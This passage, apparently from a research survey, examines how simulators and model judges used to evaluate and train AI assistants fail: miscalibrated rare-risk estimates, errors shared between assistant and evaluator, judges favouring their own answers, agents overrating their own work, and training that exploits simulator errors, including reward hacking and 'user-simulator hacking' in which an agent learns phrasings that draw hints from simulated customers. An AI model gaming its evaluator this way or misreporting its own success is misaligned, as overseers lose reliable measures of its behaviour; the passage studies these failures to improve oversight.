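The models' responses often included the possibility that the growth could stop. Claude Opus 4.6's response included the possibility that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, but its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. This kind of error exaggerates the danger of an epidemic, but it would hide the danger for a start-up whose revenue has doubled every year. Telling the models what the numbers represented corrected the problem for COVID-19 but had no effect for hyperinflation.

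### Longer reasoning

The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning makes models' confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 settings. In *QuantSightBench*, more reasoning raised the share of true values that fell within Claude Opus 4.5's 90% ranges from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount.

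Other results suggest that reasoning can make models' judgments less reliable. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how confident experts were in statements about climate science. The model's overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning allowance grew from 0 to 384 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deeper reasoning made models more confident in answers that stayed wrong, and that the effect was larger for o3-mini than for Claude. In the game forecasts that Merrill and colleagues collected, the disadvantage of more capable models was larger among those with reasoning switched on.

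Reasoning probably helps most when it lets a model find an answer or notice a mistake. It may help less with predicting rare harms, where a long chain of plausible steps can make the usual outcome look more certain than it is. None of these studies tested probabilities as low as 0.5%.

### Preference training can spoil accurate probabilities

Developers might try to improve a simulator by having a judge pick the more realistic of two predicted outcomes and training the simulator on those choices. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found that this can make an accurate model's probabilities less accurate, even if the judge is always truthful.

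Researchers simulated a robot arm pushing a small cube past an object that the cube should not touch. Each push could end in 12 ways, and nine of them counted as hazards because the cube fell or touched the object. The researchers ran every push 80 times, with different values for friction, delay and position, to get the true probabilities. They then trained a small language model to predict these probabilities from a text description. On new layouts, the model's estimate of the total hazard probability was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

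Then they trained it further on comparisons. For each one, the judge looked at what had happened and chose the closer of two candidate outcomes. The training minimised

$$-\log\frac{p(w)}{p(w)+p(l)},$$

where $p(w)$ and $p(l)$ are the model's probabilities for the winning and losing candidates. This is the Bradley–Terry model, the same standard model used in RLHF. Afterwards, the model placed 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability on outcomes that never occurred in any of the 80 runs.

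A simplified example shows why. Suppose the cube ends on the target 90% of the time and falls off the table 10% of the time, and never stops at the edge in between. Whenever it reaches the target, "at the edge" is closer to the truth than "off the table", so a truthful judge prefers it. "At the edge" therefore wins 90% of its comparisons with "off the table" without ever happening. If each pair of outcomes comes up equally often, the best fit is:

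| Outcome | True probability | Bradley–Terry training | Training that knows the judge's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the target | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| At the edge | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Off the table | 10% | 3% | 10% |

The judge's answers show how often one outcome is closer to the truth than another. Bradley–Terry training treats them as showing how often each outcome occurs, so collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this error. Shi and colleagues calculated the objective's best fit in advance, and the trained model came close to it.

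The method in the last column uses the same comparisons differently. For each answer the judge gave, it adds up the model's probabilities for all the real outcomes that would have led to that answer, and trains the model to increase the total. In the robot experiment, both this method and training directly on what had happened left at most 1.4 points of probability on outcomes that never occurred. But this method requires knowing exactly how the judge decides, which is unlikely with human judges, and direct training requires observed outcomes.

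The training hides most of the risk in the simplified example, but it exaggerated the risk in the robot experiment because many of the outcomes that gained probability were hazards. With the same cutoff for acceptable risk, the model wrongly rejected about 13% of all the pushes it was trained on, up from 1.7%. A new cutoff fixed this, but finding it required the true outcomes that the comparisons were supposed to replace. About 17 to 21 points of the misplaced probability were on physically impossible events, such as a cube that had fallen but was still on the table. When the researchers removed those events, about 29 points of distortion remained, but the average loss in decision quality fell below one point.

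The experiment used one small model on one simulated task, and the researchers didn't test whether such training can also make a model underestimate hazards. But the best fit depends on the outcomes and the judge, not on the model, so the same training would push a larger model towards the same kind of error.

### Foreseeing a harm without knowing its probability

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulation in *Beyond Reactive Safety* to find harms that an assistant might otherwise miss. They wrote 100 prompts on subjects such as education, work and relationships, with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts look harmless, but following a model's answers could cause harm later.

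The method builds a tree of events that might follow from a reply. A language model describes each event and labels its likelihood and severity as low, medium or high. It then describes how particular groups of people would be affected, and the assistant uses that feedback to rewrite its reply. The method identified indirectly harmful prompts over 20% better than the alternatives. In one example based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, with the names removed, the assistant first explained how to build software that detects an emissions test. After the simulation predicted investigations and public anger, the assistant advised against building the software.

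These results show that simulating consequences can help a model identify harms it would otherwise overlook, but not that it can tell how likely those harms are. A 5% risk and a 0.05% risk could both be labeled "low", although in the insurance example they call for opposite decisions. The search also stops when every event at one level has a low likelihood, so it may never reach what follows a rare event, such as bankruptcy after the hospital bill. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't model the uncertainty in these chains of events. Of the framework's mistakes that they examined, 72% involved events that didn't plausibly cause one another.

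The labels for the 100 prompts also came from people who had read a language model's list of possible consequences, so a simulator may score higher partly for predicting the harms that language models tend to list.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask separately what could go badly wrong and how likely it is, and put the answers into the expected-value formula. The estimate then doesn't depend on whether a rollout happens to include the hospital bill. Jang and colleagues' survey results suggest that models may also give better probabilities this way than by sampling. Giving each hazard its own number should make it harder for a model to mention a risk and then ignore it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Brazil.

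A separate question can also exaggerate risk. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent instructed never to give 0% to anything that isn't truly impossible. That is sensible for a single forecast, but if a simulator gives each of 20 independent hazards at least 0.5%, the implied chance that at least one happens is at least 9.5%, whatever the real risks are.

Oversampling produces the rare outcome on purpose and then corrects for it. In the insurance example, a developer could run five rollouts with the hospital bill and five without it. Each result then counts in proportion to its probability divided by its share of the rollouts:

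$$\frac{1}{10}\left[5\times\frac{0.005}{0.5}\times(-400)+5\times\frac{0.995}{0.5}\times 1\right]=-1.005.$$

Ten rollouts now give exactly the right answer, and the evaluator also sees what the disaster would involve. But the developer has to supply the 0.005, and if they use 0.0005 instead, the same calculation gives +0.8.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with even rarer outputs, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It splits a rare event into stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities. A 0.5% risk might become a 10% chance of needing hospital treatment and a 5% chance that the treatment, if needed, costs 400 units, both of which are easier to estimate. But the method measures how often a model would produce an output, which may differ from how often the event happens in the world.

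Base rates can supply a probability from outside the model. Records of the same choice are usually too few to give a reliable estimate on their own. If 100 people skipped insurance between jobs and none got a large bill, the true risk could still be as high as 3%, twelve times the break-even point. A developer can combine these records with data from a wider population. If the wider rate is 0.5% and the developer gives it the weight of 400 people, the combined estimate is 2 in 500, or 0.4%, and buying insurance is still the better choice. The developer has to choose the weight by judging how similar the two groups are. Alur and colleagues had their system look up base rates to settle disagreements between forecasts, but they also list relying too heavily on a wrong base rate as a cause of bad forecasts.

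Researchers can also use past questions with known answers to correct a model's ranges. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true answers fell outside the model's ranges, then widened new ranges by enough to cover 99% of answers. The method worked on further questions of the same kind, but it needs enough examples to include the rare misses.

Another remedy is to score forecasts with rules that account for the tails. Merrill and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score or the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. When they scored the same forecasts at a single threshold, the more capable models looked better. In the insurance example, the simulator that forecasts 0.05% has an expected logarithmic score 22% worse than the correct forecast's, compared with a 0.4% difference in Brier score. Training can also emphasise extremes.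 *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that improved forecasts of extreme wind speeds but made forecasts of ordinary wind speeds somewhat less well calibrated.

Developers can also score the advice by its worst outcomes, for example by averaging the worst 1%. This is related to the pessimistic rewards that some training methods use. For skipping insurance, half of the worst 1% are hospital bills, so the score is −199.5 and the advice fails. But ten rollouts will still usually miss the bill, so developers need to combine this score with one of the other remedies. The score can also be too strict. If the chance of the bill really were 0.05%, the worst 1% would average −19, even though skipping insurance would be worth +0.8 on average. An assistant trained only on this score would advise against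 almost anything that could go badly wrong, however unlikely.

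## Errors the assistant and its simulator share

Asking a simulator about a possible harm helps only if its answer doesn't repeat the mistake in the advice. Suppose the person with the start-up offer has share options from their current employer that expire 90 days after they resign. The assistant has learned that people keep such options for years after leaving, so it advises resigning now and cashing them in later. A simulator that learned the same thing will show the person selling the options at a profit two years later, and the bad advice will get a high rating.

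How often this happens depends on whether the two models fail on the same questions. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of questions and both are right on 81%, so when they agree, they are wrong only 1.2% of the time (1 in 82). If they fail on exactly the same questions, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time, so comparing their answers reveals none of the errors. Using the assistant's own model as the simulator, which Liang and colleagues' theory allows, comes closest to this second case.

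### How often models make the same mistakes

Counting how often two models are right or wrong together would overstate their similarity, because accurate models are usually both right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which allows for this:

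$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. The value of $k$ is 0 if the models' errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If the assistant and simulator are each wrong on 10% of questions, and both wrong on 5%, they are both right on 85%, so $k=(0.90-0.82)/0.18=0.44$. When both models have the same error rate $p$, $k$ equals the correlation between their errors, and both are wrong on a share $p^2+kp(1-p)$ of questions.

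Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns to the options, and adjusts $c_{\text{exp}}$ to match. Across 130 models, pairs of more accurate models had higher CAPA, even when the two models came from different developers.

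Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies and with different architectures.

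Newer models also share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs with known labels. The models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If the assistant and simulator in the 10% example had that correlation, both would be wrong on 6% of questions, and the simulator would miss 60% of the assistant's mistakes. Some of the correlation may come from bad labels, since accurate models would all appear wrong on a mislabelled pair.

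The overlap can be even larger on local rules, which often matter for advice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Correlations between forecasting errors are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so every model's error contains the same outcome. Two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The 0.77 therefore can't be compared with the 0.56 for choosing between replies.

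### Do models expect plans to work?

A simulator and an assistant could also both be too optimistic about whether plans will succeed. Testing for this requires comparing predicted success with actual success, because a positive tone isn't evidence of it. A simulator could describe a failed start-up as a valuable experience and still give the right probability of failure. Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers rated assistants too generously, but rating an assistant is different from predicting whether a plan will succeed.

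In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent write solutions to 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model read each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

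Reading the solution didn't make the estimates better at separating successes from failures. Estimates that agents made before any code existed did slightly better for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. On one task, an agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because a key setting was hard to find. A reviewer who saw the finished code thought its logic was sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

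GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points more likely to succeed than other models' solutions, but Gemini 3 Pro favoured GPT's solutions over its own by 19 points, so the models weren't simply biased towards their own work. Both were overconfident about their own solutions and other models' solutions.

More recent models are still overconfident about their own success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that only some models became less overconfident after seeing their failures.

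People can also overrate plans written by models. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out research ideas written by either experts or a language model. Once expert reviewers saw the results, they lowered their scores significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas. Model judges may respond to the same qualities, since *HindSight* (2026) found that they scored ambitious, novel-sounding ideas above ones that anticipated real research.

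However, the recent models in Vivalt's study barely exaggerated the effects of interventions that human researchers had planned. The evidence that models are too optimistic is therefore strongest for their own work on computer tasks. None of these studies tested whether models overestimate the benefits of their own career advice.

Some apparent optimism is really a tendency to overstate whichever event the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance that a plan would succeed, $s^+$, and separately for the chance that it would fail, $s^-$. They measured optimism as

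$$s^+-(100-s^-).$$

By this measure, 14 models were optimistic, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic. But the score is $s^++s^--100$, where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the percentages a model gives to success and failure, so overestimating either one raises it equally. A model that gave success 30% and failure 80% would score +10 and count as optimistic. GPT-5.4-mini scored +13 by giving success about 57% on average and failure about 56%. Spiro's three models similarly overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average.

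Developers can cancel much of this tilt by asking both questions and averaging $s^+$ with $100-s^-$. For GPT-5.4-mini, the average is about 50.5%. Averaging wouldn't correct a model that consistently put success at 80% and failure at 20% when the true chance of success was 50%.

### Do models favour their own answers?

A simulator that also rates the outcome could favour its own model's advice even if it doesn't predict that the advice will work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, with gaps ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to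 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can favour its own answers without scoring them generously. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the rankings don't show which judges were right. A model may favour its own answers because it judges them with the same medical knowledge it used to write them, including the same false beliefs.

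Other researchers think most reported self-preference arises instead because a model that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise a good answer, so it sometimes chooses its own bad one by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared how readily judges chose their own inferior answers and those of other models. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own inferior answer with a probability of 39%, only 7 percentage points higher than for another model's. When they repeated earlier experiments using this comparison, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

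Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored each other's choices. Self-preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Style may therefore explain part of what Ansari and colleagues found, though choosing story elements also leaves little room for factual mistakes.

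These contrary findings don't make it safe to use the assistant's model as its simulator. A simulator that approves its own mistakes because it can't recognise them will still approve bad advice. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges favoured their own wrong answers particularly when they were bad at the task, and that they did so less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

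### Which remedies reduce shared errors?

Using another company's model as the simulator removes few shared errors by itself. In Kim and colleagues' data, being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07, partly because models with very different error rates can't have perfectly correlated errors.

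The small models were also right only 66% of the time. A majority vote of five of them and six leading models was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a harder set of safety comparisons, the larger group did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Developers should therefore choose a simulator by testing it on questions with known answers, to measure how accurate it is and how often it makes the same mistakes as the assistant.

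Hiding who wrote the advice can remove bias caused by labels, but not a false belief about share options. Chae and colleagues' judges rated the same choices about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when they were labelled "your own selection" instead of "another language model", even if the label was false. In Ansari and colleagues' test, however, naming the models slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

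Simulating the advice and its alternative side by side cancels only errors that affect both options equally. The mistake about share options doesn't cancel, because it makes only resigning look better. Self-preference doesn't cancel either if the assistant wrote one piece of advice and a person or another model wrote the other. Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own answers even when shown all eight together.

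**Looking for faults.** Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers to find bugs before estimating success, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the prompt reduced the model's general optimism without helping it identify more failures. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, but that difference could be due to chance.

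Averaging repeated runs of one model reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a false belief that appears in every run. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If the runs differed only by independent noise, averaging ten removed nine-tenths of it, and averaging unlimited runs would improve the score only to about 0.141.

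Combining different models can reduce shared errors, but only where the models disagree. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an exact identity for the average forecast $\bar p$ of $B$ models:

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1B\sum_b(p_b-y)^2-\frac1B\sum_b(p_b-\bar p)^2.$$

The outcome $y$ is 1 or 0, and the last term measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models give a 90% and an 80% chance that the person can still use the options after two years, when the options have expired. Averaging the two predictions lowers the squared error only from a mean of 0.725 to 0.7225. If the second model had given 30%, averaging would have lowered it from 0.45 to 0.36.

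Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, tested every allowed mix of five forecasts from five models on 113 questions. Leaving Grok 4 out of the best mix lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar. The researchers chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

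Agreement among many models can still look like stronger evidence than it is. By Hossain and colleagues' formula, $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$ provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For GPT, Claude and Grok, that is 1.4 judges instead of three. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went against it. Discussion doesn't necessarily help either. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that it improved forecasts in groups of different models, but not in groups of copies of the same model.

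Base rates measured by humans can correct a shared error because they come from observed outcomes. A reviewer who gave every GPT-5.2-Codex solution the average prediction of 73% would have a Brier score of 0.37 (lower is better). One who always gave the measured success rate of 35% would score 0.23 without reading any code. Models can use such figures when given them. When Cho and Koshiyama stated the base rate in the question, every model repeated it accurately. But a base rate alone can't separate good plans from bad ones, and it has to come from similar cases. A figure for all employers could lead to the same mistake about share options if most employers let people keep their options for years.

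## How training exploits a simulator's errors

An assistant can also learn new errors from its simulator, because training rewards replies that the simulator overrates. Suppose a simulator scores 1,000 possible replies to the person with the start-up offer. It scores 990 of them correctly, at values between 0 and 3, and gives 4 to the other ten, which are worth −1. Its average error is only 0.05 points, and a reply picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of those ten, but the reply with the highest score is certain to be one of them.

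A simulator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training, because training moves the assistant towards whatever scores best.

The same thing happened in an experiment with a four-legged robot. For *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers built new versions of a simulator from 10,000 rows of recorded walking, none of which contained a fall. These simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training. Controllers trained in them fell in at most one of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes of physics tests. Even with the robot's true movements as input, the simulators predicted at most 12% of real falls 0.2 seconds ahead. Training had also led the failed controllers to simulated states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than those of the original developers' controller.

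A career simulator trained mostly on success stories could have a similar gap. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a simulator good enough to rank options over a short horizon may still be unsafe to train in. It adds that training can reveal errors that ordinary accuracy tests miss.

### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a precise definition. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns in reality, and $\hat V(\pi)$ the reward it earns in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

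$$V(\pi)>V(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad \hat V(\pi')>\hat V(\pi).$$

In words, reality favours one policy and the simulator favours the other.

In the savings example, half of the people who ask have savings. Moving succeeds for 60% of savers and 20% of non-savers, and outcomes score +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for staying. This time the assistant knows who has savings, and the simulator estimates savers' chance of success correctly but puts non-savers' chance at 25% instead of 20%.

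| Policy | Savers told to go | Non-savers told to go | Real value | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 0% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bold | 95% | 20% | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| Best | 100% | 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

An error of five percentage points is enough to make this simulator exploitable, because it rates the bold policy above the cautious one when the cautious one works better in reality.

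The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. The theorem applies to any set that contains a policy and every small adjustment to it. In such a set, a simulator reverses at least one pair of policies unless its ranking of every pair matches the real one, or all the policies have the same value either in the simulator or in reality.

In the example, telling one more percentage point of savers to go adds 0.001 to both the real and the simulated value. Telling one more point of non-savers to go subtracts 0.003 from the real value but only 0.0025 from the simulated one. A policy that tells 2.75 more points of savers to go for every additional point of non-savers therefore raises the simulated value while lowering the real one. Only a simulator that gets the trade-off between savers and non-savers exactly right rules out every such combination.

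The theorem also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies, so limiting the choice to good policies doesn't prevent reversals. Those reversals may be harmless, because among policies whose real value is within 0.01 of the best, a reversal can lower the real value by at most 0.01. A developer choosing between a few finished assistants may also be safe, since a short list need not contain a pair that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. The paper gives an example of three policies that every possible simulator ranks correctly, but leaves open when an imperfect simulator can be safe for a short list.

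Training can also still end up at the right policy despite a reversed pair. In the table, the policy that is best in the simulator is also best in reality, so training that reached it would do no harm. The simulator's best policy would send non-savers to the start-up only if the simulator put their chance of success above 50%.

The paper also shows that every case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking. If a simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, one can write a faulty reward that ranks them in the same wrong order in the real world. This reward scores each combination of situation and action by how much more often the worse policy reaches it than the better policy does.

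Not all reward hacking is model exploitation, which relies on errors in the simulator. If an evaluator rewards only an encouraging tone, the score depends only on the reply, so a perfect simulator would not change it. Improving a simulator can therefore remove model exploitation without reducing this kind of reward hacking.

### How far ahead is safe?

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal counts only if reality prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the simulator prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

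$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the simulator's largest one-step error, as in the simulation lemma. For a tolerance of 0.5 and an error of 0.05,

$$H=\frac{1.5+\sqrt{0.25+40}}{2}\approx 3.9.$$

A simulator that is never more than 5% wrong about the next step is safe, in this sense, for an effective horizon of about four steps. Reaching ten steps at the same tolerance would require an error below 0.6%. The paper also gives a rougher and stricter rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which puts the horizon here at 3.2 steps. Under this rule, doubling the horizon requires cutting the error to a quarter.

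A career choice illustrates the worst case behind the formula. Suppose a person earns 1 for each month in work and nothing after losing their job. The start-up job has a 5% chance of ending each month and the old job never ends, but the simulator assigns the 5% risk to the old job and no risk to the start-up. With an effective horizon of 3.9 months, the true value of staying in the old job is 3.92 and that of leaving for the start-up is 3.42, and the simulator swaps these values. The gap is 0.5, exactly the tolerance. It grows to 3.1 with an effective horizon of ten months and to 83 with a hundred months.

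With an effective horizon of 3.9 steps, everything after the fourth step still carries about 31% of the total weight. The guarantee allows each policy's value to be wrong by up to 0.5, so a policy that the simulator narrowly prefers could be worse in reality by nearly 1, when the highest possible value is 3.9.

The formula would be difficult to apply to an advice simulator because $\delta$ is the worst error over every situation and action. If the simulator assigns probability 1 to an outcome that never happens, even in one rare situation, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1.5 steps. Measuring average accuracy can't rule that out. The proofs also assume a finite number of situations, all fully visible to the policy, whereas an assistant usually can't see the person's savings. And since the formula describes the worst case, a particular simulator may work well far beyond its safe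 horizon. Experiments are needed to show whether training actually finds the reversals.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant (a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters) with different simulated users, then tested the copies on real people. Two other language models scored each simulated conversation. These judges had access to the user's goal, but the assistant didn't.

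One simulator was an ordinary model prompted to role-play a user who makes vague requests and occasional mistakes. The other was the same model, further trained on the user messages from about 270,000 real WildChat conversations. The table gives average scores out of 100. The last row is for a third simulator, trained on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants.

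| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator, but by only 12 with the fine-tuned ones. In a separate test, 283 people doing writing tasks compared replies from two assistants over at least five turns. They showed almost no preference for the assistant trained with the role-player over the untrained one, choosing it 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the role-player.

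This doesn't meet the strict definition of exploitation, because the role-player's scores didn't reverse people's preferences. The scores showed a large improvement where people saw little or none, and they were almost equal for the two trained assistants, although people preferred one. A developer relying on the role-player would have wasted the training but not made the assistant noticeably worse.

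Suh and colleagues attribute the result mainly to overfitting to unrealistic users. An assistant trained on cooperative role-played users gets little practice with people who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps or become frustrated. The pattern within conversations fits this explanation. An assistant trained on role-played users fell further behind as the conversation went on when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but the gap stayed about the same with a role-played user.

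An overfitted assistant may be good at helping users who resemble the simulated ones, but such users are rare. Exploitation would mean raising the score without helping even those users, for example by steering an agreeable user into declaring the task finished. Training could produce this behavior just by reinforcing whatever scored well, even if it looks deliberate. A warning sign would be a score that keeps rising with the training simulator while falling with other users. In this study, every trained assistant scored higher than the untrained one with every simulator, so the results look more like overfitting than exploitation.

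Some of the improvement could still have come from learning what the two judges rated highly, since the same judges also scored the tests with other simulators. Suh and colleagues used three different judges on WildBench, a set of difficult tasks from real conversations. The assistant trained with the role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat it 68.4% of the time.

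Starting from real opening messages and giving the role-player varied personas raised the win rate from 55.4% to 61.3%. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant further gain, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. This suggests that the records of real behaviour matter more than the simulator's general ability.

*MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a simulator trained partly on human conversations. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulated users. This test included no people, and Suh and colleagues' results show that a gain with other simulators can be much larger than the gain with people.

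Developers comparing simulators can also be misled if they look at how much agents' scores drop but not at the scores themselves. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained some agents with simulated users who communicate poorly. On one benchmark, these agents' scores fell less than those of other agents when the test users became worse at communicating, but only because they had scored lower with good communicators to begin with.

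Participants in Suh and colleagues' human test chose the reply they liked at the time, which is foresight feedback, so the 58% win rate doesn't show that the assistant's help led to better results. Even the fine-tuned simulator is reliable only for conversations like those in its records. Suh and colleagues warn that as an assistant changes during training, it may steer conversations away from those records, as the robot controllers did, and into ones where the simulated user becomes unrealistic and training can exploit it.

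### When the score outside training starts to fall

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score that rose and then fell. LOGIGEN is a system from the Chinese company Baidu that generates customer-service tasks for training agents. A simulated customer explains what they want, and the agent carries it out by changing records in a database. A program then compares the database with the correct final version, so no language model judges whether the agent succeeded.

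An exact check like this prevents an agent from earning full reward with a pleasant but useless conversation, but the agent can still learn to depend on unrealistic behavior by the simulated customer. For example, a certain phrase might always get the simulated customer to reveal a detail that real customers leave out. The agent could then make the right changes to the database and earn its reward without learning how to help a customer who doesn't respond to the phrase.

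To test for this, Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two separate runs, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The runs differed only in the customer's temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies. The customer was highly predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher training rewards, and did so sooner. Its test scores also stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked around training steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned lower training rewards, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, eventually passing the other agent's.

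A developer who watched only the training reward would therefore have picked the worse agent and trained it for too long. Stopping at the peak would have given a better agent, but finding the peak required a second simulator.

Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the customer. The curves are consistent with that, but the agent may instead have become so used to DeepSeek's way of writing that it misunderstood GPT-4.1. Either could have caused the fall, and reading the conversations from before and after the peak would help to show which did. GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so its scores don't show how the agent would have done with real customers.

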